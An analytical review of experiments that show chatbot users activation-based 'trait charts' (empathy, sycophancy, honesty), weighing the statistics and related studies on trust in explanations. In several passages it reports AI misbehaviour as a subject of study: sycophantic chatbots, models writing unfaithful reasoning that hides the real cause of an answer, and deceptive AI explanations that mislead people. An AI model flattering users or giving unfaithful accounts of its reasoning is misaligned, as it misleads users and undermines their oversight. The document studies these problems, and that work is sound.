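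These results also don't rule out an effect of the chart on design. Calculated from the published figures, the 95% confidence interval for its effect on the number of prompts runs from about 0.4 fewer to 0.5 more per person. The control group averaged only 0.58 revisions, so the chart could have almost doubled revisions, or cut them by more than half, without this study detecting it. An experiment of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.63 standard deviations.

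The message counts are similarly imprecise. The same kind of interval for the difference runs from about 3.4 fewer messages in the chart group than in the control group to 1.5 more. Karny and colleagues counted messages to see whether the chart helped people create more engaging chatbots, but longer emotional support conversations are not necessarily better.

### What people expected before they saw a chart

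The study's clearest statistical result comes from the first survey and does not concern the effect of the chart. In that survey, all 80 participants predicted their chatbot's traits from the prompt they had just written, rating each on a scale from 0 to 10 with a trait at one end and its opposite at the other. The researchers converted these ratings to the same scale as the trait scores and compared the two.

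People's predictions correlated with their prompts' scores. For empathy the correlation was 0.68, so people whose prompts scored higher generally expected more empathy. They were much less accurate at predicting the level of each score, and the average prediction differed significantly from the average score on 11 of 15 labels. The researchers left out the sixteenth label, "toxic", because no one's prompt registered as toxic.

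| Compared with the trait scores, people | Labels, with the size of the gap (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|
| expected too much | encouraging (1.19), casual (1.06), honest (1.06), funny (1.04), factual (0.98), empathetic (0.74), antisocial (0.23) |
| expected too little | serious (1.82), sycophantic (0.42), formal (0.35), respectful (0.29) |
| showed no significant gap | hallucinatory (0.18), discouraging (0.17), social (0.03), unempathetic (0.01) |

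The figure for "respectful" is a recalculation. The 0.169 printed in the paper is probably a copying error, because it does not match the reported test statistic and is identical to the value for "discouraging".

Unlike the trust result, nine of these eleven gaps remain significant when the significance threshold is divided by fifteen to correct for multiple tests. The two exceptions are "respectful" and "antisocial".

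Karny and colleagues interpret this pattern as an optimism bias, in which people overestimate desirable traits and underestimate undesirable ones. The results fit the first part reasonably well, since people expected their chatbots to be more encouraging, honest, factual and empathetic than the scores indicated. But sycophancy was the only undesirable trait they underestimated. They overestimated "antisocial" and were about right on "unempathetic", "discouraging" and "hallucinatory". Their largest error was on "serious", which the researchers class as neutral.

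Counting 11 errors also overstates the number of separate mistakes, because the 15 traits come from only eight questions. Someone who rates a chatbot too close to "honest" on one scale will tend to overestimate its honesty and underestimate its sycophancy with the same answer. The tests compare group averages, so they do not show that a typical person was wrong about 11 traits, although Pataranutaporn says in the MIT Media Lab interview that people incorrectly predicted their chatbot's personality on 11 of the 15.

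The researchers acknowledge that the rating scale may have caused some of the errors. With the midpoint at 5, participants had only five steps in each direction, each worth 20 percentage points. The researchers suspect that this made predictions look more extreme than people intended. They suggest asking about each trait and its opposite separately, on scales from 0 to 10.

Participants also did not know that 100% "empathetic" stood for the most extreme of the researchers' test prompts. Someone who asked for a kind, patient listener might reasonably answer 9 out of 10, which converts to 80%, without meaning that the chatbot would come close to that extreme. Part of the apparent overconfidence could therefore come from participants and researchers using different scales.

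Neither problem explains why people expected too little seriousness, formality and sycophancy. They may really have underestimated these traits, or the scores may be offset, since the method includes no check that a neutral prompt scores zero. If the funniness scores of all prompts were shifted towards "serious", people would seem to expect too much humour and too little seriousness, which is what the study found. The formality and sycophancy pairs show the same pattern. The study included no human ratings of the chatbots' replies, which could distinguish between the two explanations.

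This matters most for sycophancy, because the claim that users need a warning relies heavily on it. The gap was moderate, and the sycophancy vector was one of the weaker ones in the validation tests. The result gives reason to suspect that people underestimate how much their prompts invite flattery, but it doesn't yet measure the size of that error.

The chart did not noticeably change how confident people felt. The experiment cannot show whether the chart corrected any of these errors, because the survey after the chat did not repeat the questions where people predicted the traits.

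### Why designs may have stayed the same

Pataranutaporn considers it one of the most interesting findings that trust was higher but designs were unchanged, and concludes in the MIT Media Lab interview that "transparency alone is not enough". The paper gives several possible reasons why the chart had so little effect on what people did, some better supported by the data than others.

Karny and colleagues think the task may have been too easy. Most sensible descriptions of a supportive companion lead to similar chatbots, so there may have been little to correct. Consistent with this, no prompt registered as toxic, and people without the chart were already satisfied with their characters. But if the sycophancy scores are right, people's prompts were more sycophantic than they expected, so the chart did show some of them an unexpected flaw. They may not have minded, or may not have noticed a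 modest red wedge beside several long green ones.

The researchers also suggest that people need to use the chart repeatedly before they can act on it. Participants in the chart group generated fewer than two charts on average, too few to learn how changing the wording affects the chart. This is consistent with the explanation but does not test it, because nobody used the chart over several sessions. Some participants said that ten minutes was too short to refine a character, but all those quoted were in the control group.

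The paper also suggests that nothing made participants stop and think. It proposes adding "cognitive forcing functions", features that interrupt quick, automatic judgements, such as a reminder to consider what the chart implies for the prompt. The experiment did not test this, since everyone in the chart group saw the same version.

The experiment's design gave people another reason not to revise, which the paper does not discuss. Editing the prompt erased the conversation, and the chart group then had to generate a new chart before continuing. With a timer running on the screen, keeping an imperfect chatbot may have seemed better than starting again. This would have discouraged revision in both groups, perhaps slightly more in the chart group.

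The chart also did not show which words in a prompt led to a score. Karny and colleagues propose highlighting influential words and phrases in future versions, which might have helped one participant whose prompt explicitly asked for truth and honesty. The chart indicated that the chatbot would not prioritise them, and the chatbot then gave false information. The participant had read the forecast correctly but could not tell from the chart what else to change in the prompt.

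## Does it help people judge how a chatbot will behave?

The first MIT experiment did not settle whether a chart corrects people's expectations. In the 2026 experiment, Karny and colleagues had 246 people rate a chatbot's traits before and after talking to it, with or without a chart, and compared the ratings with the trait scores. People who had a chart gave ratings somewhat closer to the scores. After the chat, most of this benefit seems to have come from the chart that kept updating, and a chart fixed at the start may have helped little. A basic weakness of the result is that the researchers judged people's ratings against the same scores that the charts displayed.

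### Two chats, the first without a chart

The participants were English speakers in the United States, recruited through Prolific, with an average age of 40. Each talked to two chatbots that the researchers had set up. The "Assistant" was compliant and formal, while the "Role-play" chatbot was bold, independent and willing to adopt any character. About half the participants talked to the Assistant first.

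Both sessions followed the same steps. Participants clicked to reveal a blurred system prompt one sentence at a time, then answered a question about whether the AI had instructions always to obey the user. Next they rated the AI on six scales from −10 to +10, each running between opposite traits such as "sycophantic" and "honest". After talking freely with the AI for ten minutes, they rated the same traits again based on what they had observed.

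Nobody saw a chart in the first session. For the second, the researchers randomly assigned 81 people to no chart, 85 to a static display and 80 to a dynamic display. The first session measured how well each person did unaided, so the researchers could adjust for this when comparing the groups. Everyone completed both sessions, so practice cannot explain a difference between the groups.

People without a chart saw a panel headed "Traits to Monitor" that listed and defined the six traits. The other two groups saw identical sunburst charts while making their predictions.

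The dynamic display also had a "drift panel", a graph of one trait's score over the conversation. Clicking a point brought back the chart from that moment and scrolled to the message before it. After each turn, the software marked the trait that had changed most with pulsing outlines and a notice in the chat. The dynamic group therefore had a history and alerts as well as more recent scores, and the experiment cannot show which of these made the difference.

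### How the researchers measured error

To put ratings and trait scores on the same scale, the researchers divided each rating by 10. Calibration error is then

calibration error = √[ ((r₁ − s₁)² + (r₂ − s₂)² + … + (r₆ − s₆)²) / 6 ]

where r is a person's rating of a trait and s is the trait score. Suppose someone rates a chatbot's empathy at +8, or 0.8, when the score is −0.2. The gap is 1.0. If the gaps on two other traits are 0.7 and 0.1, and the person is exactly right on the remaining three, the squared gaps add up to 1.5. Dividing by six gives 0.25, and the square root is 0.5. The plain average of the six gaps is only 0.3, so the measure penalises a few large misses more than many small ones.

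Scores change during a chat, so people's judgements can be compared with more than one set of scores. The researchers compared predictions with the opening scores, computed from the system prompt. They compared ratings made after the chat with the opening scores, the final scores and the average over all turns. They used the average as the main comparison for these ratings because they had asked people to judge the chatbot's behaviour over the whole conversation. That choice is sensible, but they recommend preregistering future replications (publishing the analysis plan before collecting data), which implies that they did not preregister this study.

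### How people did without a chart

The table gives the average calibration error in the first session, when nobody had a chart.

| Ratings compared | Assistant | Role-play |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions with opening scores | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Ratings after the chat with opening scores | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Ratings after the chat with average scores | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Ratings after the chat with final scores | 0.70 | 0.73 |

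These errors are large. An error of 0.6 is equivalent to being six points off on every trait, on a scale from −10 to +10. Picking ratings at random from the whole scale would give an expected error of about 0.58 if all the true scores were zero, and about 0.76 if they were all halfway to one end. Participants also did little better than chance at telling which side of zero a trait was on. Their end-of-chat ratings fell on the same side as the final scores about 52% of the time.

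Karny and colleagues conclude that people are badly calibrated and that talking to the chatbot does not help. Errors were higher after the chat whether the researchers used the opening, average or final scores. Using only the opening scores would have been slightly unfair to anyone who noticed a real change during the chat.

The same figures could instead mean that the scores do not match the chatbot's replies well. That would explain why participants' ratings ended up further from the scores after ten minutes of observing the behaviour the scores are meant to describe. The validation tests do not rule this out, because they compared the scores only with the instructions in a prompt.

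The 52% figure adds to this doubt, because it would be surprising if adults who had read a chatbot's instructions and talked to it did no better than chance at telling whether it was robotic or human-like, or toxic or respectful. The human ratings in the validation suggest that people can judge such traits from written instructions, at least when the instructions target one trait at a time. But if the scores are offset from zero, some traits will fall on the wrong side of zero however well people judge them. The published results do not show how much of the error comes from people and how much from the scores.

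Participants were less accurate about the role-play chatbot, both before the chat (p = .007) and after it (p = .019). Karny and colleagues suggest that this is because its prompt is more ambiguous and its behaviour shifts more in response to what users write. Their evidence for the second reason is from simulated conversations, in which a single message moved the scores by an average of 0.25 for the role-play chatbot and 0.23 for the assistant. That difference is statistically significant but is only a fifth of a point on the participants' scale, so it can't explain much. The ambiguity of the prompt is a more plausible reason, because a chatbot willing to play any character has no fixed way of behaving for users to predict.

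### What the charts changed

Karny and colleagues planned two comparisons for the second session: both chart groups combined against the group without a chart, and the dynamic display against the static one. A negative d means that the first-named group had less error. The last column converts each d into the chance that a random person from that group would have a lower error than a random person from the other, assuming errors follow a bell curve.

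| Comparison | Ratings and scores compared | d | p | Chance of lower error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any chart against none | Predictions, opening scores | −0.49 | <.001 | 64% |
| Any chart against none | After the chat, opening scores | −0.34 | .013 | 60% |
| Any chart against none | After the chat, final scores | −0.35 | .009 | 60% |
| Any chart against none | After the chat, average scores | −0.36 | .008 | 60% |
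| Dynamic against static | After the chat, average scores | −0.32 | .037 | 59% |

The benefit of having some kind of chart is consistent across all four measures, and adjusting for people's first-session errors gave similar results. But the benefit is fairly small in absolute terms. The published first-session figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.17. If errors varied as much in the second session, a d of −0.36 is a reduction of about 0.06, or a little over half a point on the participants' scale. A typical error would fall from around 0.66 to 0.60.

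The advantage of the dynamic display is less certain. It was significant on only one of the four measures, and its p-value of .037 is above the Bonferroni threshold of .0125 for four tests. Adjusting for first-session errors lowers the p-value to .018, which is still above the threshold. Karny and colleagues argue that they don't need a correction because they planned the comparisons in advance. That is a reasonable argument for making two comparisons, but it doesn't address the choice among several sets of scores.

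Seeing a chart did not help people tell which side of zero a trait was on (p = .67). This is odd, because the side is the easiest thing to read from a sunburst chart. The dynamic group received the latest scores throughout the chat and reported consulting the chart for their final ratings.

Error can fall if people give less extreme answers, even if they are no better at judging which side of zero a score is on. Suppose a trait's score is 0.2 and someone rates it at −0.6, an error of 0.8. If short wedges on the chart lead that person to answer −0.3 instead, the error falls to 0.5, although the rating is still on the wrong side. Some of the measured benefit could therefore come from learning that scores tend to be moderate. The researchers could test this by checking whether people with a chart gave ratings closer to zero than people without one on every trait, including those with high scores.

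The benefits after the chat came mainly in the role-play conversations. The display's effect differed significantly between the two personas (p = .024), and Karny and colleagues argue that charts help most where a chatbot is hardest to judge. This would matter for companion apps, which often use expressive characters rather than formal assistants. However, the conversations lasted only ten minutes, and the researchers note that companion relationships can run for weeks and hundreds of messages.

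The experiment did not directly test whether people could recognise or anticipate changes in AI behaviour, although Pataranutaporn says in the MIT Media Lab interview that participants became significantly better at both. Participants rated the overall level of each trait but were not asked when a trait had changed or in which direction. The closest test is the comparison with the final scores, where the dynamic display had no significant advantage over the static one.

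### What a chart fixed at the start adds

The most important comparison for pre-use disclosure is between the static display and no chart, but Karny and colleagues do not report it, even in the appendix. They still say in the abstract of the revised paper that both the static and the dynamic interface improved people's ratings, but the effect size they give there (d = −0.36) pools the two.

The missing comparison, between the static chart and no chart, can be estimated from the two reported ones. If the two chart groups together did 0.36 standard deviations better than the group without a chart, and the dynamic group did 0.32 better than the static one, then the static group did about 0.20 better than the group without a chart, and the dynamic group about 0.52 better. With 85 and 81 people, a difference of 0.20 is not statistically significant (p of about .2), and the 95% confidence interval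 runs from an improvement of about 0.5 to a worsening of about 0.1. The static chart may have helped a little, or not at all. An experiment would need almost 400 people in each group to detect a difference of 0.20 reliably.

The two chart groups had seen the same thing before the chat, so the pooled effect of −0.49 is a fair estimate for the static chart. It shows that people can use a forecast when it is in front of them. This is relevant to someone deciding whether to start using a chatbot, because they make that decision before the chat. But the quality of the decision depends on the accuracy of the forecast, and the person must still judge the chatbot later in the conversation.

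A fixed chart can mislead users by going out of date during a chat or by anchoring their judgement to the opening forecast, as the cases of two of Karny and colleagues' participants, P146 and P234, illustrate. If a chatbot's empathy score starts at 0.6 but falls so far that it averages 0.1 over the conversation, someone who still trusts the chart will be wrong by 0.5. The problem is worse with a role-play chatbot, because the software computes the chart before the user has given the chatbot a character to play.

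The group results also provide weak evidence of anchoring. Karny and colleagues compared later ratings with the opening scores partly to detect it, since people who stick to the forecast will give ratings close to those scores. People with a chart did stay closer to them than people without one. The evidence is weak because the ratings would show the same pattern if the scores had changed little and people had judged them well.

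People rated the static chart clearer than the dynamic display, with averages of 1.15 and 0.60 on a scale from −3 (confusing) to +3 (clear) (p = .044). The two displays got similar overall ratings for practical usability. The dynamic group rated the drift panel 4.96 out of 7 for helpfulness on average, and reported checking their chart considerably more often than the static group did (d = 0.68). Some of the dynamic display's advantage may therefore come from getting people to look at it more.

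### Confidence and trust

Before the first session and after the second, participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they could predict the chatbot's behaviour, how well they could predict negative behaviour, and how much they trusted it. People without a chart became more confident in their predictions, by 0.41 points (p = .046), and more trusting, by 0.27 points (p = .014). People with a chart showed no such increase.

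Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) take this as a sign that charts restrain overconfidence. In the abstract of the first version of their paper, *Multi-Turn Neural Transparency*, they wrote that transparency "reduced overconfidence". They softened this to "helping temper overconfidence" in the revised abstract.

Even the milder claim needs a direct comparison between the groups, which the paper does not report. An increase can be significant in one group and not in another even when the two increases are almost the same size. The result for confidence is also only just below the threshold. If the groups did differ, the charts might have shown people how much they had been missing, or lowered their confidence by confusing them.

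The pattern also differs from the first experiment, where Karny and colleagues found higher trust but no difference in confidence among people with a chart. Participants in that experiment had designed their own chatbots, while those in the second study assessed someone else's.

### Marking people against the chart's own numbers

In the 2026 experiment, the trait scores were both the information on the chart and the standard for judging people's answers. A lower calibration error therefore shows a better understanding of the chatbot only if those scores are accurate. Similarly, if a thermometer reads five degrees too high, people who can see it will give estimates closer to its reading than people who cannot, but their estimates of the actual temperature may be worse.

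A chart also shows people what a typical score looks like on the researchers' scale. People without a chart had to guess this, as in the first experiment, so their calibration error includes any mismatch between their idea of the scale and the researchers'.

One participant, P224, found the chatbot's replies kind during a role-play conversation, but its score was on the unempathetic side. Under the calibration measure, this is counted as P224's mistake, and the error would have been smaller if P224 had ignored the replies and copied the chart. Yet kindness depends partly on how a reply comes across to the person reading it, in this case P224.

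There are two plausible explanations. The model may have produced warm phrases while its activations resembled those behind its colder replies, in which case the chart showed something P224 could not see. Or the empathy vector may not have measured empathy properly in that setting. The researchers built it from answers to short questions, not from role-play, and Lampinen and colleagues had already found that some directions reverse their meaning as a model takes on a role. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) adds that a single harmless instruction to adopt a viewpoint can reorganise many of a model's internal representations at once. Neither study tested the MIT empathy vector, but both are reasons to check it before deciding that P224 was wrong.

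This doubt also affects the finding that charts help most with role-play, because that help was measured as a gain in agreement with the scores, and the scores are most open to question in role-play.

Karny and colleagues partly accept the objection. They describe the prediction task before the chat as mainly a check that people understood the chart. But they reply that the ratings after the chat required more than reading answers off the display.

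The reply is correct about what people did. Neither display showed the average score over the conversation, so participants had to form an overall impression. They also did not copy the numbers when they could have. Before the chat, all six correct answers were on the screen, and anyone who copied them onto the rating scale would have had an error close to zero. By the same rough conversion as before, the chart reduced the average error by less than 0.1, so many people must have misread the percentages or given more weight to their own reading of the prompt.

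But the objection holds even if participants did not copy the numbers. The average is made up of the scores that the dynamic group saw one after another, so anyone influenced by the display would tend to move towards that average. It is therefore not an independent standard, even if combining the scores takes some effort. A group that saw convincing but false charts would probably also move towards the false numbers, and would seem better calibrated if the researchers marked them against those numbers.

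The chatbot's actual behaviour would provide an independent standard for checking users' predictions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) shows how such a test can work, although it covers explanations that models write about themselves, not readings of their activations. Its 28 participants predicted how a model would answer follow-up questions, first without explanations and then with them. Their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but the share of correct predictions rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. The study scored predictions against the model's actual answers, so participants could not improve their scores merely by agreeing with the explanation.

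The MIT researchers could apply the same principle to the conversations they have already recorded. They could ask people who had not seen the charts to read the transcripts and rate the six traits, then recalculate each participant's error against those ratings. If participants with a chart were still more accurate, the circularity objection would be much weaker. The result is hard to predict, because internal readings do not always add much to what a model's outputs show. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) added internal states to a strong error detector based on a model's outputs. Its performance improved by only 0.004 on one task and 0.039 on another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

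### Other experiments with non-experts

The two MIT experiments appear to be the only ones so far that show ordinary users a chatbot's internal readings without also letting them alter the model's activations. Two other studies from 2026 are similar enough to be useful.

In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), people talked to a chatbot called Day for a month. The researchers then interviewed them and showed each person the profile Day had built of them, along with its communication strategies, conversational goals and memories of their conversations. This material came from readable software records, not from measurements of activations. The researchers explored how seeing it affected people's sense of who had controlled the conversation, but did not test whether people could predict Day's behaviour.

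PatchLens does show activations. It displays the words closest to a model's internal state at each layer, so that people can watch a prediction take shape. Lincroft and colleagues compared it with Transformer Explainer, a popular teaching tool that illustrates how a small language model works. Afterwards, 61 non-experts answered 13 multiple-choice questions on how language models produce text.

PatchLens users answered an average of 7.44 questions correctly, and Transformer Explainer users answered 8.66. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.78 fewer correct answers with PatchLens to 0.34 more, so it is unclear whether Transformer Explainer taught people more. PatchLens users still rated their own understanding about the same as the other group did (3.45 out of 5, against 3.30), and they found the work less mentally demanding. Ease and a feeling of understanding are therefore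 poor substitutes for testing what people know, which is a reason to be cautious about the high ratings that the MIT charts received.

The comparison is limited evidence about the effects of disclosure, because both tools show people some of a model's inner workings and there was no group without such information.

An earlier workshop had a different effect on confidence. Lincroft and colleagues taught 13 philosophy graduate students to read a model's internal states using a programming notebook. Some became more confident that they could explain how a model produces text, but others, who had been the most confident at the start, became less so. One described being "more aware of how confused I am". The researchers regard this loss of confidence as a healthy correction because the same students were making competent observations. But the workshop had few participants and no comparison group,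 so the drop may also reflect the tendency of extreme answers to become more moderate when people answer the same question again.

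## Is a rise in trust a good sign?

A rise in trust is a good sign only if the chatbot is trustworthy, which neither MIT experiment tested. Their results also seem to conflict on whether a chart raises trust. In the smaller experiment, people who had seen a chart trusted their chatbot more after the chat than people who had not. In the larger one, trust and confidence rose significantly only among people without a chart.

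### Why the two trust results differ

Karny and colleagues (2025) compared how much the groups trusted the chatbot at the end, whereas Karny and colleagues (2026) looked at how much trust had changed since the start. That change did not differ significantly between the groups in the smaller experiment, and the paper on the larger one reports no test of the difference, so neither experiment has shown that a chart affects how trust develops.

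A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the missing test would be inconclusive. The calculation assumes that individual changes varied as much among the 165 people with a chart as among the 81 without one. If average trust did not change among people with a chart, the 0.27-point difference between the groups would be just significant (p of about .04). If it rose by 0.1 points, too little to count as a significant increase, the p-value would be about .2. The evidence on confidence is weaker, because the difference between the groups would miss significance (p of about .1) even if people with a chart did not change. Showing that charts temper overconfidence would probably require evidence that confidence fell among people who had one.

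The timing of the first trust rating may also have affected the results of the larger experiment. The chart groups were introduced to the chart before they first rated their trust, and the other groups were not. If the introduction made the system seem more open or more carefully built, it would have raised the first rating and left less room for an increase. In the smaller experiment, both groups gave their first rating before anyone had seen the chart or its explanation.

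The first trust ratings in the two experiments also measured different things. Participants in the smaller experiment rated a companion they had just described. Those in the larger one had not yet read either system prompt, so they rated a chatbot they knew nothing about. They gave their final rating after chatting with two different chatbots. The first chat, in which nobody had a chart, could have diluted any effect of the chart on trust.

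The question in the smaller experiment also included a reminder that models can be sycophantic or honest, and someone who had just seen a long "honest" wedge could take it as the answer. The 2026 paper describes its trust question only in general terms, so the wording may explain some of the difference.

Another plausible reason is who made the chatbots. In the smaller experiment, the chart gave people feedback on a chatbot they had made themselves. Most had presumably asked for a kind companion, so the typical chart was probably reassuring. In the larger experiment, people assessed chatbots someone else had made. They were told to watch for changes in personality, and the dynamic display drew attention to every change, which encouraged them to look for problems.

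A useful chart would raise trust in a well-behaved chatbot and keep it low for an erratic one. The researchers could test for this with data they already have, because the software also scored the control group's prompts in the smaller experiment. If the chart informed people's trust, trust should follow the scores more closely in the chart group than in the control group. Neither paper reports such an analysis. Until someone runs it, chance remains a good explanation for the smaller experiment's result, which is not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

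### Trust that follows quality

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) calls trust warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Researchers can test this by changing the system's quality and seeing whether trust changes with it. If people trust a chatbot just as much after someone makes it worse, their trust was unwarranted, even if the original chatbot was excellent.

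Users can seldom observe quality directly, so they rely on cues. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) describes research in which people tended to trust answers that contained references, even when the references were irrelevant or made up. Fluent, well-structured answers also seemed more trustworthy, whether or not they were accurate. A trait chart is another cue. The trust it produces is warranted only to the extent that the chart is accurate and people respond to what it shows.

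An experiment could test whether people respond to what the chart shows or just to having a chart. Researchers would randomly give people an accurate chart, a false one or none, and would use both an honest chatbot and a sycophantic one. The table shows the results to expect from each kind of response, compared with having no chart.

| What people see | If they respond to the chart's content | If they respond to having a chart |
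|---|---|---|
| Accurate chart of an honest chatbot | Trust rises | Trust rises |
| Accurate chart of a sycophantic chatbot | Trust falls | Trust rises |
| Flattering false chart of a sycophantic chatbot | Trust rises, unless the replies give the chatbot away | Trust rises |

The accurate chart of a sycophantic chatbot would distinguish between the two explanations. The flattering false chart would show how easily a company could mislead its users. A chart with random scores would also be useful, since it would contain no information about the chatbot that could explain a consistent rise in trust.

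None of the three direct studies of interpretability disclosures included a false or random chart. The larger MIT experiment used two contrasting chatbots, but participants did not rate their trust in each separately, so the researchers cannot compare trust in the two.

Karny and colleagues (2026) warn in their ethics statement that a provider could make a chatbot look less sycophantic than it is, and that users might then judge its answers to be more factual. Their experiments did not test how many users would be deceived, but studies of other kinds of explanation give some idea.

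### Explanations without content

People sometimes respond to the form of an explanation even when it contains no information. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (1978), Langer, Blank and Chanowitz had someone ask to jump the queue for a photocopier. When the request was small, 60% of people agreed if they heard no reason, 94% if the person said they were in a rush, and 93% if the person gave the empty reason "because I have to make copies". For a larger request, the empty reason worked no better than giving no reason, so people may look harder at an explanation when more depends on it.

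Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. They built a prototype that recommended food and tested it on 30 people in three groups. One group saw no explanation, one saw a real explanation, and one saw a "placebic" explanation, which had the form of a reason but conveyed nothing. The placebic and real explanations produced similar levels of trust, though such a small experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Still, research on trait charts lacks a comparison group like the placebic one.

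Describing an AI to people before they talk to it can have a similar effect. Pataranutaporn, who also worked on both MIT chart experiments, tested this with Liu and colleagues in *Influencing Human–AI Interaction by Priming Beliefs About AI* (2023). They told each of 310 people that a mental-health chatbot had either caring or manipulative motives, or none. People who believed the chatbot was caring rated it more trustworthy, more empathetic and better at its job, although every group used the same system.

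Of the people told that the chatbot was caring, 88% came to see it that way, but only 44% of those told that it was manipulative believed the warning. If trait charts work similarly, a long green wedge may reassure people more than a long red one alarms them, which would be a serious weakness in a tool meant to warn users.

The 2023 study also found signs of a feedback loop, in which the user's expectations and the chatbot's replies reinforced each other. Someone who expects a caring chatbot may write more warmly and receive warmer replies. A chart shown before the first message could therefore partly cause the behaviour it forecasts. If so, a match between the forecast and the chatbot's behaviour would not prove that the forecast was right about the system prompt.

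These studies used empty or unsupported statements, but accurate information about how a system works can also fail to make people more discerning. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues ran preregistered experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple statistical model. Some saw how the model weighed each feature, such as the number of bathrooms, while others saw only the same model's predictions.

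Participants who saw the workings of a model with few features were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its advice more closely. They were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Understanding a model's output and knowing when to distrust it are evidently separate skills. The second MIT experiment measured something like understanding, but no study of trait charts has measured whether users know when to distrust a model's output.

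### What visible reasoning does to trust

With reasoning traces, researchers have many more chances to study what happens when people see an apparent record of a model's workings. The record is often inaccurate. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how language models reason, describes experiments in which researchers added the correct answer to the question as a hint. The models often invented a derivation for the answer without mentioning the hint.

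The problem also occurs with ordinary questions. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Models sometimes answered yes to both, with a coherent argument each time. The researchers present preliminary evidence that the models were biased towards "yes" or "no" and then justified that answer. Anyone who saw only one of the arguments would have little reason to doubt it.

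According to the review of transparency research in the 2026 MIT paper, explanations that accompany a model's answers raise trust, but the size of the effect depends less on whether they are correct than on how the system presents them. The review cites two studies, *Why Would You Suggest That?* (Sharma and colleagues, 2024) and *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun and colleagues, 2026). Palod and colleagues report that participants in the 2024 study found answers with unfaithful explanations as trustworthy as answers with genuine ones when they saw each on its own.

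Trust falls when flaws are obvious. In *Critical or Compliant?*, 800 people each read one chain of reasoning about whether the behaviour in a scene was morally acceptable. Some chains were intact, and each of the others had one kind of error added.

| Reasoning shown | People who reported an error | Average trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| A key step missing | 39.4% | 2.86 |
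| Self-contradictory | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Details invented | 66.3% | 2.22 |

The paper emphasises how little people's trust depended on the quality of the reasoning, but in these figures trust was lower for every kind of error. Even for missing steps, which the paper describes as leaving trust largely unchanged, the drop of 0.37 points was statistically significant. People were worse at noticing missing steps than contradictions. Trait charts have a similar problem, since a user who sees eight reassuring traits may not think to ask about one that isn't shown, such as whether the chatbot encourages dependence.

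The researchers also varied the tone. People's odds of reporting an error were about 39% lower with confident wording than with neutral wording, but their stated trust in the system did not change. A trust rating can therefore miss an important effect of presentation. A polished chart might make users less watchful without changing their ratings, and the MIT experiments would not have detected this.

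High helpfulness ratings call for similar caution. Palod and colleagues asked people whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. People said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments, which a different model had written afterwards, but for only 56.5% of the reasoning traces, which came from the model that gave the answer. When people said a trace had helped them understand, they accepted more answers (87%, against 36% when they said it had not) but judged them less accurately (56% correct, against 67%).

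The helpfulness figures are one more reason not to take the first MIT chart's high helpfulness rating as proof of understanding. They do not prove that feeling helped caused the errors, because people chose their own ratings and the unhelpful traces more often led to wrong answers.

A fifth group in the same experiment saw arguments both for and against each answer. These participants accepted 68% of the correct answers and 47% of the wrong ones, while people who saw only the answers accepted fewer of the correct ones and more of the wrong ones. Warranted trust should produce this pattern, but the evidence is weaker than Palod and colleagues suggest when they conclude that two-sided explanations improve people's judgement. Overall accuracy was about 7 percentage points higher than with answers alone, a gap that chance could easily produce with roughly 200 judgements per group. People who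 saw reasoning traces were just as accurate overall.

The idea would be easy to try on a trait chart. For example, the display could include a note beside the "truthful" wedge that the hallucination score tracked the requested level poorly in validation tests. It could also point out words in the prompt that suggest a different forecast from the one shown. Users might then trust the chart less but use it better.

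### Explanations designed to mislead

The largest of these experiments, reported in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), tested explanations for false claims. The 1,192 participants each rated 20 statements, either news headlines or trivia, from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). They then received feedback from an AI and could change their ratings. Half the feedback was wrong. Some people saw only a label, such as "This is FALSE", while others also saw a reason the researchers had generated with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model.

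For news headlines, a wrong label without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in the false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in the true ones by a further 0.72, and both changes were statistically significant. The label was wrong in the same way with or without the explanation, so the explanation itself made people's beliefs less accurate.

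Danry and colleagues also claim in their title that deceptive explanations convince people more than honest ones. They did not preregister this comparison, and it is harder to interpret because they measured persuasion as the distance a rating moved. Someone who rates a true headline at 4 can move only one point when an honest AI confirms it, but three points when a deceptive one denies it. This extra room to move may partly explain why deceptive explanations changed ratings more. The claim is also in the title of the version published at a 2025 conference, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*.

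The 2026 MIT paper cites the published version as evidence that unfaithful explanations increase trust in AI. However, the experiment in the 2024 version measured changes in belief, and the researchers used people's trust in the AI only to test whether it affected those changes. People who trusted the AI more were more influenced by wrong labels. Trust did not significantly change how much the explanations added to this influence, so wariness of AI did not clearly protect people from a plausible explanation.

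Deceptive AI explanations were less effective at making people believe false headlines when their reasons did not support their conclusions. The same was not clearly true when the AI cast doubt on true headlines. A chart wedge labelled "75% honest" gives readers no reasoning to check, so a false trait chart might be harder to see through than a false argument, although people could still compare it with the chatbot's replies. But a chart also contains no persuasive prose, so it might influence people less. Only an experiment with false charts could show which effect is larger.

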